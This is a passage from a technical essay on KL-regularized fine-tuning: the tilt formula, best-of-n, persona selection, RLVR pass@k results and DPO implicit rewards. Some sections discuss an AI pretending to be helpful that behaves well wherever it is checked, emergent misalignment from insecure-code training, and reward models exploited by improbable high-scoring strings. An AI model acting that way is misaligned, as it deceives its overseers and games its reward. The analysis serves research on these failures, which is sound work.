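In both stable configurations, Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of β gave better results. When β is small, though, the tilt formula describes the finished model poorly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the base model solves a problem one time in a hundred. At β = 1, the tilted model solves it 2.7 per cent of the time. At β = 0.05, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^20, about 485 million, so the tilted model almost never fails. Real models trained this way still make mistakes, so their training must have ended well short of the optimum.

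With β = 0, if B and C both earned 1 and A earned nothing, every split between B and C would be equally good, so there would be no single optimum to stop short of. As β approaches zero from above, the tilted distribution approaches 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, the base model's own proportions. In the formula, even a very weak penalty therefore determines the split between equally good answers, but its effect may be too small to matter in a finite training run.

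A weak penalty can also help keep training stable, whatever the final distribution. Large training runs often save time by generating text with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In Shah and colleagues' experiments of this kind, training was unstable without a KL penalty, and even β = 0.005 stabilized it when they used either of the stable configurations.

#### Errors in the reward

The derivation assumes that Z is finite, but extreme rewards can break this assumption. Kwa and colleagues study rewards that are the sum of true quality and an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite at every β, and we can find policies with expected reward as high as we like and KL from the base model as small as we like.

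For example, suppose the base model writes a certain garbled string once in a trillion replies, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of a million. A policy that writes this string once in a thousand replies raises its expected reward by about 1,000, even though its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.02 and its other 999 replies are no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. They tested two open reward models by scoring thousands of random and model-written texts, and the scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random tokens. They also searched for high-scoring strings. The best one they found was so improbable that writing it 1 per cent of the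 time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by only a few hundredths.

These were small reward models from around 2023. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. They add that training wouldn't necessarily find the bad policies, because many other kinds of policy also score well. A reward of 0 or 1 from a program that checks answers is bounded, so it can't cause this failure, although the program can still accept a wrong answer.

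### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also favour high-reward completions without training, by drawing n completions from the base model and returning the one with the highest reward. With n = 4 on the toy prompt, the returned completion is A only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13. B has probability 0.53 and C has 0.34.

No temperature gives these probabilities, because the ratio of B to A would require 2^(1/β) to be about 8, and the ratio of C to A would require about 4. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 0.84 and a KL of 0.52 from the base model, while the tilt with the same KL has an expected reward of 0.87. This small gap exists because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Raising C's reward to 100 would leave best-of-4 unchanged, but the tilt at β = 1 would produce C almost every time.

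Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, worked out exactly when the two methods agree. Assume that no two completions have the same reward, and let F(r) be the share of the base model's output that scores below r. Best-of-n returns a given completion when it is among the draws and the other n − 1 score lower, so it multiplies the base probability by nF(r)^(n−1). The tilt multiplies it by e^(r/β)/Z. The two factors are equal for every r only if

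$$F(r)=\exp\!\left(\frac{r-b}{\beta(n-1)}\right)\quad\text{for } r\le b$$

This describes rewards with a maximum b and a tail that thins exponentially below it. The match is exact only for rewards that vary continuously. With d equally likely outputs and a reward of the same shape, the KL divergence between the two methods' output distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

Best-of-n can make a completion at most n times as likely, whereas the tilt has no such limit. Even with n = 1,000, the garbled string from the heavy-tailed example would appear about once in a billion replies. This protection weakens as n grows, because best-of-n approaches selecting only outputs above an ever higher reward threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that such selection yields no gain in quality when the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed.

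For long outputs, best-of-n and the tilt converge in a weaker sense. Balasundaram and Rameshwar assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and that the reward is a sum of local scores, though raters usually judge a reply as a whole. Under these assumptions, if n grows exponentially with the length of the text, the KL between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by the length, goes to zero. The total KL can still grow. For a 200-token reply and a KL budget of 0.1 per token, the required n is e^20, or about 485 million samples.

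## Whether a tuned model is the base model under a condition

Suppose the reward is a verdict, 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". On the toy prompt, let a judge accept the two completions that name Paris. The base model writes one of them 40 per cent of the time, and the tilted model does so 64 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, we get the base model conditioned on "yes":

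$$\pi_0(x\mid \text{yes})=\begin{cases}\pi_0(x)/\pi_0(\text{yes})&\text{if the judge accepts }x\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Sampling from the base model and discarding every rejected text would produce the same distribution. Some researchers think fine-tuning in general works this way, with training selecting among behaviours the base model already had.

### Conditions on a text and on its author

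In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a base model as a predictor of what a camera pointed at the world would record, where the "camera" is the process that collects and filters web text. In this view, a prompt conditions the predictor on having observed a particular text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with more evidence than fits into a prompt, and reinforcement learning can impose an indirect condition, such as "some text that people find helpful". They call the claim that RLHF works this way the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. They were unsure whether it holds, because RLHF might instead turn the predictor into some sort of agent.

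Even if a tuned model is the base model under some condition, the feedback may not determine which one. A reward of 1 whenever a cat is in the frame corresponds to an obvious condition. A reward for images that people find beautiful doesn't, because the model could come to predict images from a more beautiful world, images that suit this rater's taste, or images made by somebody who wants the rater's approval. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about helpfulness, since good ratings fit "a very helpful AI" and "an AI pretending to be helpful" equally well.

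Suppose, for illustration, that the base model gives probability 0.08 to the replies in a dialogue coming from a helpful AI, 0.02 to a pretender, and 0.90 to authors who would never write the rewarded replies. If the helpful AI and the pretender would write the rewarded replies equally often, conditioning on those replies gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A million more examples of the same kind would leave the ratio at four to one. Only feedback on a situation where the two would act differently can change it, but by assumption the pretender behaves well wherever somebody is checking.

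This is a condition on the author, and the tilt formula has no variable for the author. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it implies nothing about how training on coding questions will change answers about history. Conditioning on an author does have such implications, so experiments can contradict it.

### Selecting a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, gave the current version of the view in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. An earlier post on the blog Astral Codex Ten described ChatGPT as a simulator that had learned to play a single character.

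The best evidence that a tuned model is the base model under a condition comes from unexpected generalization. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also made it express a wish to harm people. This makes sense if the training examples are evidence about who is writing, because people who slip vulnerabilities into code are more likely to be malicious. The same code no longer has this effect when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The tilt formula alone does not explain the difference.

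Marks and colleagues report that detectors for concepts, fitted to a base model's internal activity, usually still work on the tuned model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted a direction in the network's activity for each of four character traits at successive checkpoints of pretraining, then added these directions to the internal activity of the finished OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Directions from early in pretraining still changed how strongly the tuned model expressed the traits.

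Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does more than condition the base model. One study that Marks and colleagues cite found features that exist only in the tuned model, though these made up under 1 per cent of the total, and many such features relate to refusals or the dialogue format. Another found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is simply conditioning. They also warn that features inherited from the base model may be easier to interpret, which would make inheritance look more complete than it is.

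### How much changes, token by token

If tuning only selects from what the base model can already produce, the base model should rank the tuned model's words highly. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,000 instructions. Llama-2-7b-chat wrote each reply by always taking its most likely token, and the paper measured how the base model ranked each of those tokens given the same preceding text. The base model ranked 77.7% of them first and 92.2% in its top three. Across three pairs of base and tuned models, only 5 to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot".

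The gap between the two models also shrank as the reply went on, which we would expect from conditioning. Once the text so far makes a "yes" certain, conditioning on "yes" no longer changes the base model's next-token probabilities.

Lin and colleagues then tried prompting a base model instead of tuning it. They put a general instruction and three fixed examples of well-written replies before each question. On ratings of helpfulness, safety and four other qualities, this method matched or beat Mistral-7b-Instruct, which its developers had tuned on demonstrations, and Llama-2-70b-chat, which had also been through RLHF.

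The token counts make the two models look closer than they are, though. The base model saw the tuned model's preceding words at every position, which is a strong hint. A few unlikely tokens can also make a whole text very unlikely. If 6 per cent of the tokens in a 200-token reply fall outside the top three, and the base model gives each of those 12 tokens a probability of 1 per cent, the probability of the reply is at most 10⁻²⁴. The prompting result is better evidence, because three examples are a simple condition that anyone can apply. But these are models from 2023, tuned largely for style. Training on mathematics and code is a harder case for the view.

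### Answers the base model almost never gives

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In one controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, with eight attempts per problem and no KL penalty, and tested it on 821 others.

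| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the success rate of a single attempt and slightly lowered the share of problems that 256 attempts could solve. On the 30 problems of the two 2024 AIME contests, a publicly released reinforcement-learning version of the same model solved 19, all among the 23 that the base model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes the model sample good reasoning more efficiently but adds no new kinds of reasoning. But in their experiments, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

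Lucky guesses are a problem for this test. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64 per cent chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on problems it rarely solved. They found at least one sound derivation for five of the six AIME problems they checked.

The fall in pass@256 in the right-hand column also counts against the strict conditioning view. Conditioning on correctness, or tilting towards it at any β, raises the success rate on every problem the base model sometimes solves, so pass@256 could not fall. Something must be narrowing the model more than a condition would. Dropping the KL penalty doesn't fully explain this, because a small penalty gave similar pass@1 and a much lower pass@128.

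The narrowing seems to happen early in each solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) counts the different first calculations in 256 attempts at each of 200 problems. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 10.2 per problem and the version trained by reinforcement learning averaged 3.3, while pass@256 fell only from 96.5% to 95.0%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it means. A problem the model solves one time in eight already has a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1, so further training on it can't raise that score but can still make the model's outputs less diverse. In their run, most of the decline came late. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, pass@1 on two hard test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.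 Some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts also became solvable, and training only on problems with no observed success raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

A model can fail 256 times in a row on a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds on average twice in a thousand attempts, this will happen 60 per cent of the time, so some "new" solutions would appear without any training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) controls for this by subtracting the problems that only the starting model solved. It compares 20 released models with the models they started from, giving each model eight attempts at every problem under a token limit. The starting models were not base models in the sense used here, because they had already learned to write long chains of reasoning.

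Yang splits the gain from training into finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and reach, which is solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Under tight limits, most of the change came from finishing, and the starting models closed much of that gap when they had more tokens. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved, about five (3.5 per cent) still fit that description after Yang resampled or read the answers.

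Eight attempts is a lenient standard for "cannot solve", since a model that solves a problem one time in ten will fail all eight 43 per cent of the time. That makes the small reach more convincing. Yang's main physics set excluded problems that another model, which he used to start a separate training run, never solved. This filter could hide some reach, so he also checked 671 unfiltered problems.

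A smaller test in *What Broke & Why* (2026) had the same result. With 64 attempts each, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, so the developers cancelled a longer run. They note that they did not try the prolonged training recipe that other researchers claim produces real expansion. Yang included one model trained that way, ProRL v2, and all of its gain on physics came from finishing its answers.

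The clearest expansion so far relied on a teacher. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports training with a teacher-guided curriculum on 128 problems that the base model had failed 64 times each. Averaged over nine benchmarks, this matched or beat ordinary training on all 2,000 problems, and it raised AIME scores at every k up to 256. The teacher adds information that the base model's own attempts don't contain, so this looks more like learning from a stronger model's solutions than like selection.

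Reinforcement learning without a teacher can reinforce only what it samples. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training succeeds if the base model picks the right step often enough at the start. If it doesn't, training can settle on wrong steps that sometimes earn the reward anyway, whereas the exact tilt has no such threshold.

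### What "already had" can mean

A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a base model gives some probability to every text, and the tilt can make any text common. If a correct proof has probability one in a billion and earns a reward of 1, the tilted model produces it 33 per cent of the time at β = 0.05 and 99 per cent of the time at β = 0.04. In both cases we can say that the base model already had the proof, but we learn almost nothing from this because it is true of every text.

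The KL divergence of the conditioned model from the base model measures how selective the condition is. It equals −log π0(yes), which is the number of bits the condition supplies when the logarithm is in base 2.

| What the condition selects | Share of the starting model's output | Bits supplied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completions that name Paris | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| An answer the model gives once in 256 attempts | 1/256 | 8 |
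| A one-in-a-billion proof | 10⁻⁹ | 30 |
| One particular 200-token proof, from a model that picks among 100,000 tokens at random | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 |

In the last row, the starting model contributed nothing, and the condition contains the entire proof. Yue and colleagues concede that uniform sampling would eventually find any solution, so they restrict their claim to practical numbers of attempts. Without that restriction, the claim would be trivial. Most problems that the trained models solve need only about 8 to 10 bits of selection, and a training run can find those solutions by trial and error. It would almost certainly not find the one-in-a-billion proof. Twenty passes through 2,000 problems at eight attempts each makes 320,000 attempts, and if every problem had one such proof, the expected number found would be 0.0003.

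The few bits needed to pick out a right answer can still be hard to supply. Pass@256 assumes a checker that recognizes the right answer among 256 samples, and someone asking a base model an open question has no such checker. Training supplies those bits in advance for every later question of the same kind, which is a gain even if the base model could already produce each answer. A tuned model can also contain solutions that it no longer starts on its own. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* describes a test for this. The experimenter supplies a first calculation that the base model reaches and the tuned model doesn't, then measures how often the tuned model completes the solution.

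What we can elicit from a model also depends on the prompt. The same base model may be very unlikely to give a polite, well-organized answer to a bare question but quite likely to give one after Lin and colleagues' three examples. So a claim that the base model "had" a behaviour should include how much effort it would have taken to elicit that behaviour, and with what help.

### Whether a condition is a preference

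Formally, a tuned model and the base model under a condition are interchangeable, since the tilt can be read as Bayesian conditioning on a judge saying "yes", with the reward setting the probability of that answer. But the same kind of selection can have different results depending on what it selects from. If we record a thousand throws of fair dice and keep only the sixes, the dice that rolled them are no more likely than the others to roll a six again. If an employer hires only applicants who pass an honesty test, the people hired will include some good liars and some people who already valued honesty before the test.

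A similar question for a base model is whether it contains anything with preferences to select. Its text depicts characters who have preferences, and changing the character changes the measured preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate set of utilities over the same 500 tasks for Gemma-3-27B, an instruction-tuned model, under each of 15 character descriptions and with no description. It then grouped these sets to pick out characters whose preferences differed. If a one-paragraph prompt can replace a set of preferences, those preferences belong to the character at least as much as to the network.

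An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that some preferences spread beyond the assistant character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a probability exercise, which the model tends to favour, and a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the message by writing the result of the flip. It wrote "heads", which meant the exercise, 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time. Across 50 variants, the tuned model leaned towards the favoured task, while its base model stayed around 50 per cent.

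If tuning had conditioned only the Assistant's replies, the coin would have stayed fair, but a condition on the whole text would bias it. Suppose the base model continues with something unacceptable nine times in ten after "tails" and never after "heads". Keeping only acceptable texts then makes "heads" 91 per cent likely (0.5 out of 0.55), without any preference about the coin. Marks and colleagues also offer several explanations, ranging from a network that has taken on the Assistant's preferences to one that predicts stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers.

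A more informative version would have the coin decide between two harmless tasks, one of which the tuned model usually picks. A yes-or-no condition on harm would leave the coin fair, but a graded preference between the tasks would bias it if that preference extended to the user's side of the dialogue.

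## Reading an implicit reward off a tuned model

The coin experiment looked for a preference in what a model writes. With access to both the base and the tuned model, we can also calculate one from their probabilities, by solving the tilt formula for the reward:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which can be computed from just the probabilities the two models give the text x. The second term, β log Z, is the same for every reply to a given prompt. On the toy prompt at β = 1, the tilted probabilities (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) are 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5 times the base probabilities, so the implicit rewards are −0.470, 0.223 and 0.916. Adding β log Z = 0.470 recovers the original rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4.

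For a real model nobody can compute Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got rid of it by putting the formula into the Bradley–Terry model of raters' choices. That model depends only on differences in reward, so β log Z cancels:

$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat r(y)-\hat r(x)}},\qquad \hat r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here π is the language model in training. DPO minimizes the average of −log P over the raters' comparisons. This is the same loss developers use to train a separate reward model, except that the reward is a function of the language model's own probabilities. After training, no further policy optimization is needed, because π is already the optimal policy for the reward it defines.

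Each comparison pushes up the log-probability of the preferred reply and pushes down that of the rejected one. The strength of the push is β times the probability that the current model gives to the rejected reply winning. At the start π equals π0, so every implicit reward is zero and that probability is one half. Raters with the toy rewards choose C over A in four comparisons out of five. Once the model predicts this correctly, the probability is 0.2 in each of the four comparisons that C wins and 0.8 in the one that A wins, so the pushes cancel. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a version without this probability weighting could make the model degenerate.

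### What the probabilities leave open

The calculation recovers the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that neither the raters' choices nor the optimal policy depends on that constant. Because the constant is unknown, implicit rewards can't be compared between prompts. If every reply to one prompt is excellent, every reply to another is terrible, and raters have no preference among replies to the same prompt, all the implicit rewards are zero.

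The sign of an implicit reward doesn't mean much either. The average implicit reward over the reference model's own replies equals −β KL(π0, π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. On the toy prompt the average is −0.12. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies before DPO, so the preferred replies are what the reference produces, and their average implicit reward has to fall below zero during training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this to explain why DPO lowers the probability of the replies people preferred, which had puzzled practitioners. In their summarization runs, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the initial fine-tuning, the preferred summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

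The scale of the implicit reward depends on β, which an observer can't infer from the probabilities. Suppose developers tune the toy model at β = 0.5, which gives probabilities of 0.176, 0.353 and 0.471, and an observer assumes β = 1. The observer still ranks the replies correctly, but the implicit rewards are twice as far apart as the true ones, so the observer predicts that raters choose C over A 94 per cent of the time instead of 80.

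Gaps in the comparisons cause more trouble than the scale does. If raters compare only B with C, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of C's probability to B's, which should be 2 to 3. The tilted model has this ratio, but so does a model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, and that model hardly ever answers the question. Both reach the minimum loss, although the original objective would score them very differently because of its KL penalty. In practice, A's probability depends on the network's starting point and on how its parameters are shared between texts. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and related losses regularize sub-optimally and traces this to the step that replaces the reward with a log-ratio.

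### Rewards for single tokens

The log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so each token has an implicit reward too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues worked out what it measures:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(sa)-V(s)$$

A token's implicit reward is any reward the token earns plus the change it causes in the soft value. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sum the advantage.

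In the earlier example, the base model gave tokens a and b equal probability, and a good ending, with reward ln 4, was more likely after b. The implicit rewards are 0.172 for b and −0.208 for a. The implicit reward for a good ending is then 0.744 after b and 1.124 after a. The total is 0.916 on both paths, which is ln 4 minus the soft value at the start. The reward for the good ending is larger after a because a good ending was less likely from there.

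The terms V(sa) − V(s) are a case of reward shaping. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding the change in any function of the state to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and that without knowledge of the environment these are the only additions guaranteed to do so. Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards behind a base model therefore carries over to a tuned one:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}+v(s)-v(sa)$$

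Setting v to the soft value recovers the developers' reward, which was zero until the end of the text, while setting v to zero gives the log-ratio. Raters' choices can't show which of these rewards is right, because they all predict the same preferences between replies to one prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues (2024) also prove.

Cao and colleagues showed that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant by watching agents with the same reward act in two sufficiently different environments, or discount the future at two different rates. The first method is of little use when a model only writes text, because each token is just added to the text, so the environments can hardly differ.

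Even so, token-level rewards may be useful if they fall on the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to tune Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The implicit reward was low at the altered words and about the same as before elsewhere, although the raters had judged only whole summaries. This is encouraging, but the researchers examined only a few examples by eye, and they call for larger studies.

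They also tested the reward through search. The log-probability of a text under the tuned model is its reward divided by β, plus its log-probability under the reference, up to a constant, so searching for likely summaries should also find better ones. Keeping five candidates at each step instead of one raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more candidates, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, which they attributed to over-optimizing the learned reward.

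Developers can also use these numbers to train on partial answers. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the probabilities of intermediate steps give each step a score, whereas a final verdict scores only the whole answer. PRIME, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, computes step-by-step rewards from the log-ratio between a scoring model and its reference.

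### The choice of reference

Any two distributions that give nonzero probability to the same texts define an implicit reward, even if no training has taken place. For example, developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, which changes its probabilities slightly. Suppose compression turns the toy base model into (0.625, 0.25, 0.125). At β = 1 the implicit rewards of the compressed copy are 0.04 for A, −0.18 for B and 0.22 for C. The compressed copy is therefore the exact optimum for someone who would choose C over B 60 per cent of the time, although nobody holds that preference and the rewards come only from rounding errors.

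The calculation also works in reverse. With the tuned model as the reference, the base model has implicit rewards of 0.470, −0.223 and −0.916, as though a model that answers questions had been trained not to. The probabilities alone don't show which model came first.

The choice of reference can even reverse the order in which the implicit reward ranks the completions. The table shows the implicit rewards for the same tuned model at β = 1, once with the base model as the reference and once with a reference that gives each completion a probability of one third.

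| Completion | Tuned probability | Implicit reward, base reference | Implicit reward, uniform reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.375 | −0.470 | 0.118 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.223 | 0.118 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.916 | −0.288 |

C has the highest implicit reward against the base model and the lowest against the uniform reference, because the uniform column is the model's log-probability reward plus a constant. Both columns are correct in the sense that KL-regularized fine-tuning from either reference, using that reference's column of rewards, produces the same tuned model. The only reason to prefer the first column is that the model was tuned from the base model.

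History can mislead an observer as well, since many developers publish a base model and a finished model but not the stages between. Suppose supervised fine-tuning first moves the toy model to (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and preference training with the usual rewards then moves it to (0.04, 0.48, 0.48). Against the supervised model, the implicit rewards have the right differences. Against the base model, they also include everything that the demonstrations changed:

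$$\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi_0}$$

C's implicit reward then exceeds A's by ln 72, which predicts that raters choose C over A 98.6 per cent of the time. The actual raters chose C 80 per cent of the time.

An implicit reward is therefore a way of writing the difference between two models. It is more than notation when it predicts something that wasn't used to produce it, such as raters' choices between replies outside the training data, or good behaviour in a new setting.

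### Predicting held-out preferences

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the first of these tests in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO model on the same preference data, then checked how often each gave the preferred reply the higher score. They used three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out comparisons from the training source, the two did about equally well, with the ordinary reward model ahead in 52 per cent of experiments. On comparisons from other sources, the ordinary reward model was ahead in over 90 per cent of experiments, and the DPO model's implicit reward was 3 per cent less accurate on average and 7 per cent less accurate at most.

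A few percentage points of accuracy can matter when developers reuse the reward. Lin and colleagues (2024) had Gemma-2B write new replies, used either an ordinary reward model or the implicit reward to label the better ones, and ran DPO again on the labels. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on a standard test of instruction-following was 10.1 per cent after the first DPO run. After two rounds, it was 13.9 per cent with the ordinary reward model's labels and 11.1 per cent with the implicit reward's.

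Razin and colleagues found a larger gap that followed a pattern. They trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, once on general chat and once on mathematics. The table shows the share of comparisons each kind ranked correctly; guessing would score 0.5.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
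| Chat | The same replies, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, most clearly in a small experiment where each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The training data labelled four fixed replies expressing agreement as better than four expressing disagreement. The implicit reward and an ordinary reward model both ranked these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the replies, the ordinary reward model was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right about 2 per cent of the time, which means it almost always preferred disagreement.

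The cause is that probabilities add up to one. If training makes a reply more likely to open with "Yes", other openings must become less likely, including "Certainly", which means the same thing. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem, because it computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole reply, and replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. Razin and colleagues derive this from the training updates by assuming that the representations stay fixed, and their experiments gave consistent results when the representations could change. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close the gap.

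These failures show that the implicit reward misdescribes the raters, who presumably like "Certainly" as much as "Yes". It still describes the tuned model correctly, because it is defined by that model's probabilities. An exact tilt would have treated the paraphrases alike, so the results also show how far a real DPO run can end up from the formula that motivates it.

The implicit reward can contain information that sampling from the model doesn't reveal. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3 per cent of the time, against 98.0 per cent for an ordinary reward model. When prompted to generate a route,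 the same model never produced a correct one. Razin and colleagues prove that this is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. At β = 1, a 95 per cent preference for correct routes requires their probability to rise by at most a factor of 19, so routes that began with a probability of one in a billion would still almost never be generated.

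So a tuned model may have learned a distinction that its replies hardly show. The ratios have other uses too. For example, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two replies' implicit rewards to choose training data.

### When the environment changes

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses simulated robots to test whether learned rewards still lead to sensible behaviour when the route to the goal changes. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. In the adversarial version, one network learns to distinguish the expert's actions from a policy's, the policy is trained to fool it, and the reward is extracted from the first network. If that reward can depend freely on states and actions, the method converges to the logarithm of the expert's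 probability for each action, which is the log-probability reward.

Fu and colleagues also tried a reward that depends only on the state, and added a separate term to absorb the shaping. They then changed the environment and trained a new policy on each learned reward. In one task, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze, and they moved the gap in the wall from the left to the right. In the other, a four-legged robot called an ant has to run forwards with its two front legs shrunk and disabled. Higher scores are better in both tasks.

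| What carries over to the new environment | Maze | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The imitating policy itself, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Reward on states only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-action reward did no better than copying the old behaviour, and encouraged the policy to go round on the left, where there was now a wall. The state-only reward came close to the true one because it rewarded being near the goal. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, which the expert had never done, but it scored well below what the true reward achieved.

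Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, then under a mild condition on the environment, a state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior equals the true one up to a constant, and so works in every environment. They also prove that a reward that works in every environment must depend only on the state. Restricting the reward to the state hurts performance when the true reward also depends on actions. In an imitation task with a simulated running cheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing, the state-only reward scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840.

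MacDermott and colleagues suggest a similar test for separating real goals from spurious ones, since a real goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change. But a language model's state is its own text, so restricting the reward to depend only on the state rules nothing out.

### Applying the difference to another model

For a text-only model, the closest equivalent of a new maze is a new starting model. On the toy prompt, suppose another base model has probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Tilting it with the true rewards at β = 1 gives (0.083, 0.417, 0.5). Multiplying its probabilities by the first pair's ratios (0.625, 1.25, 2.5) and renormalizing gives exactly the same result, so the implicit reward transfers when it is computed against the correct reference. The log-probability reward doesn't transfer, because multiplying by the tuned probabilities (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) and renormalizing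 gives (0.22, 0.56, 0.22), which makes C less likely than before. This reward carries the first base model's tendency to produce questions into the second, much as the robot's reward carried over the old position of the wall.

A technique called proxy tuning uses this kind of transfer. It takes a tuned model and its untuned version, often small ones, and multiplies a third model's next-token probabilities by the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's. This steers the third model without changing its parameters. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) connect proxy tuning to their token-level analysis.

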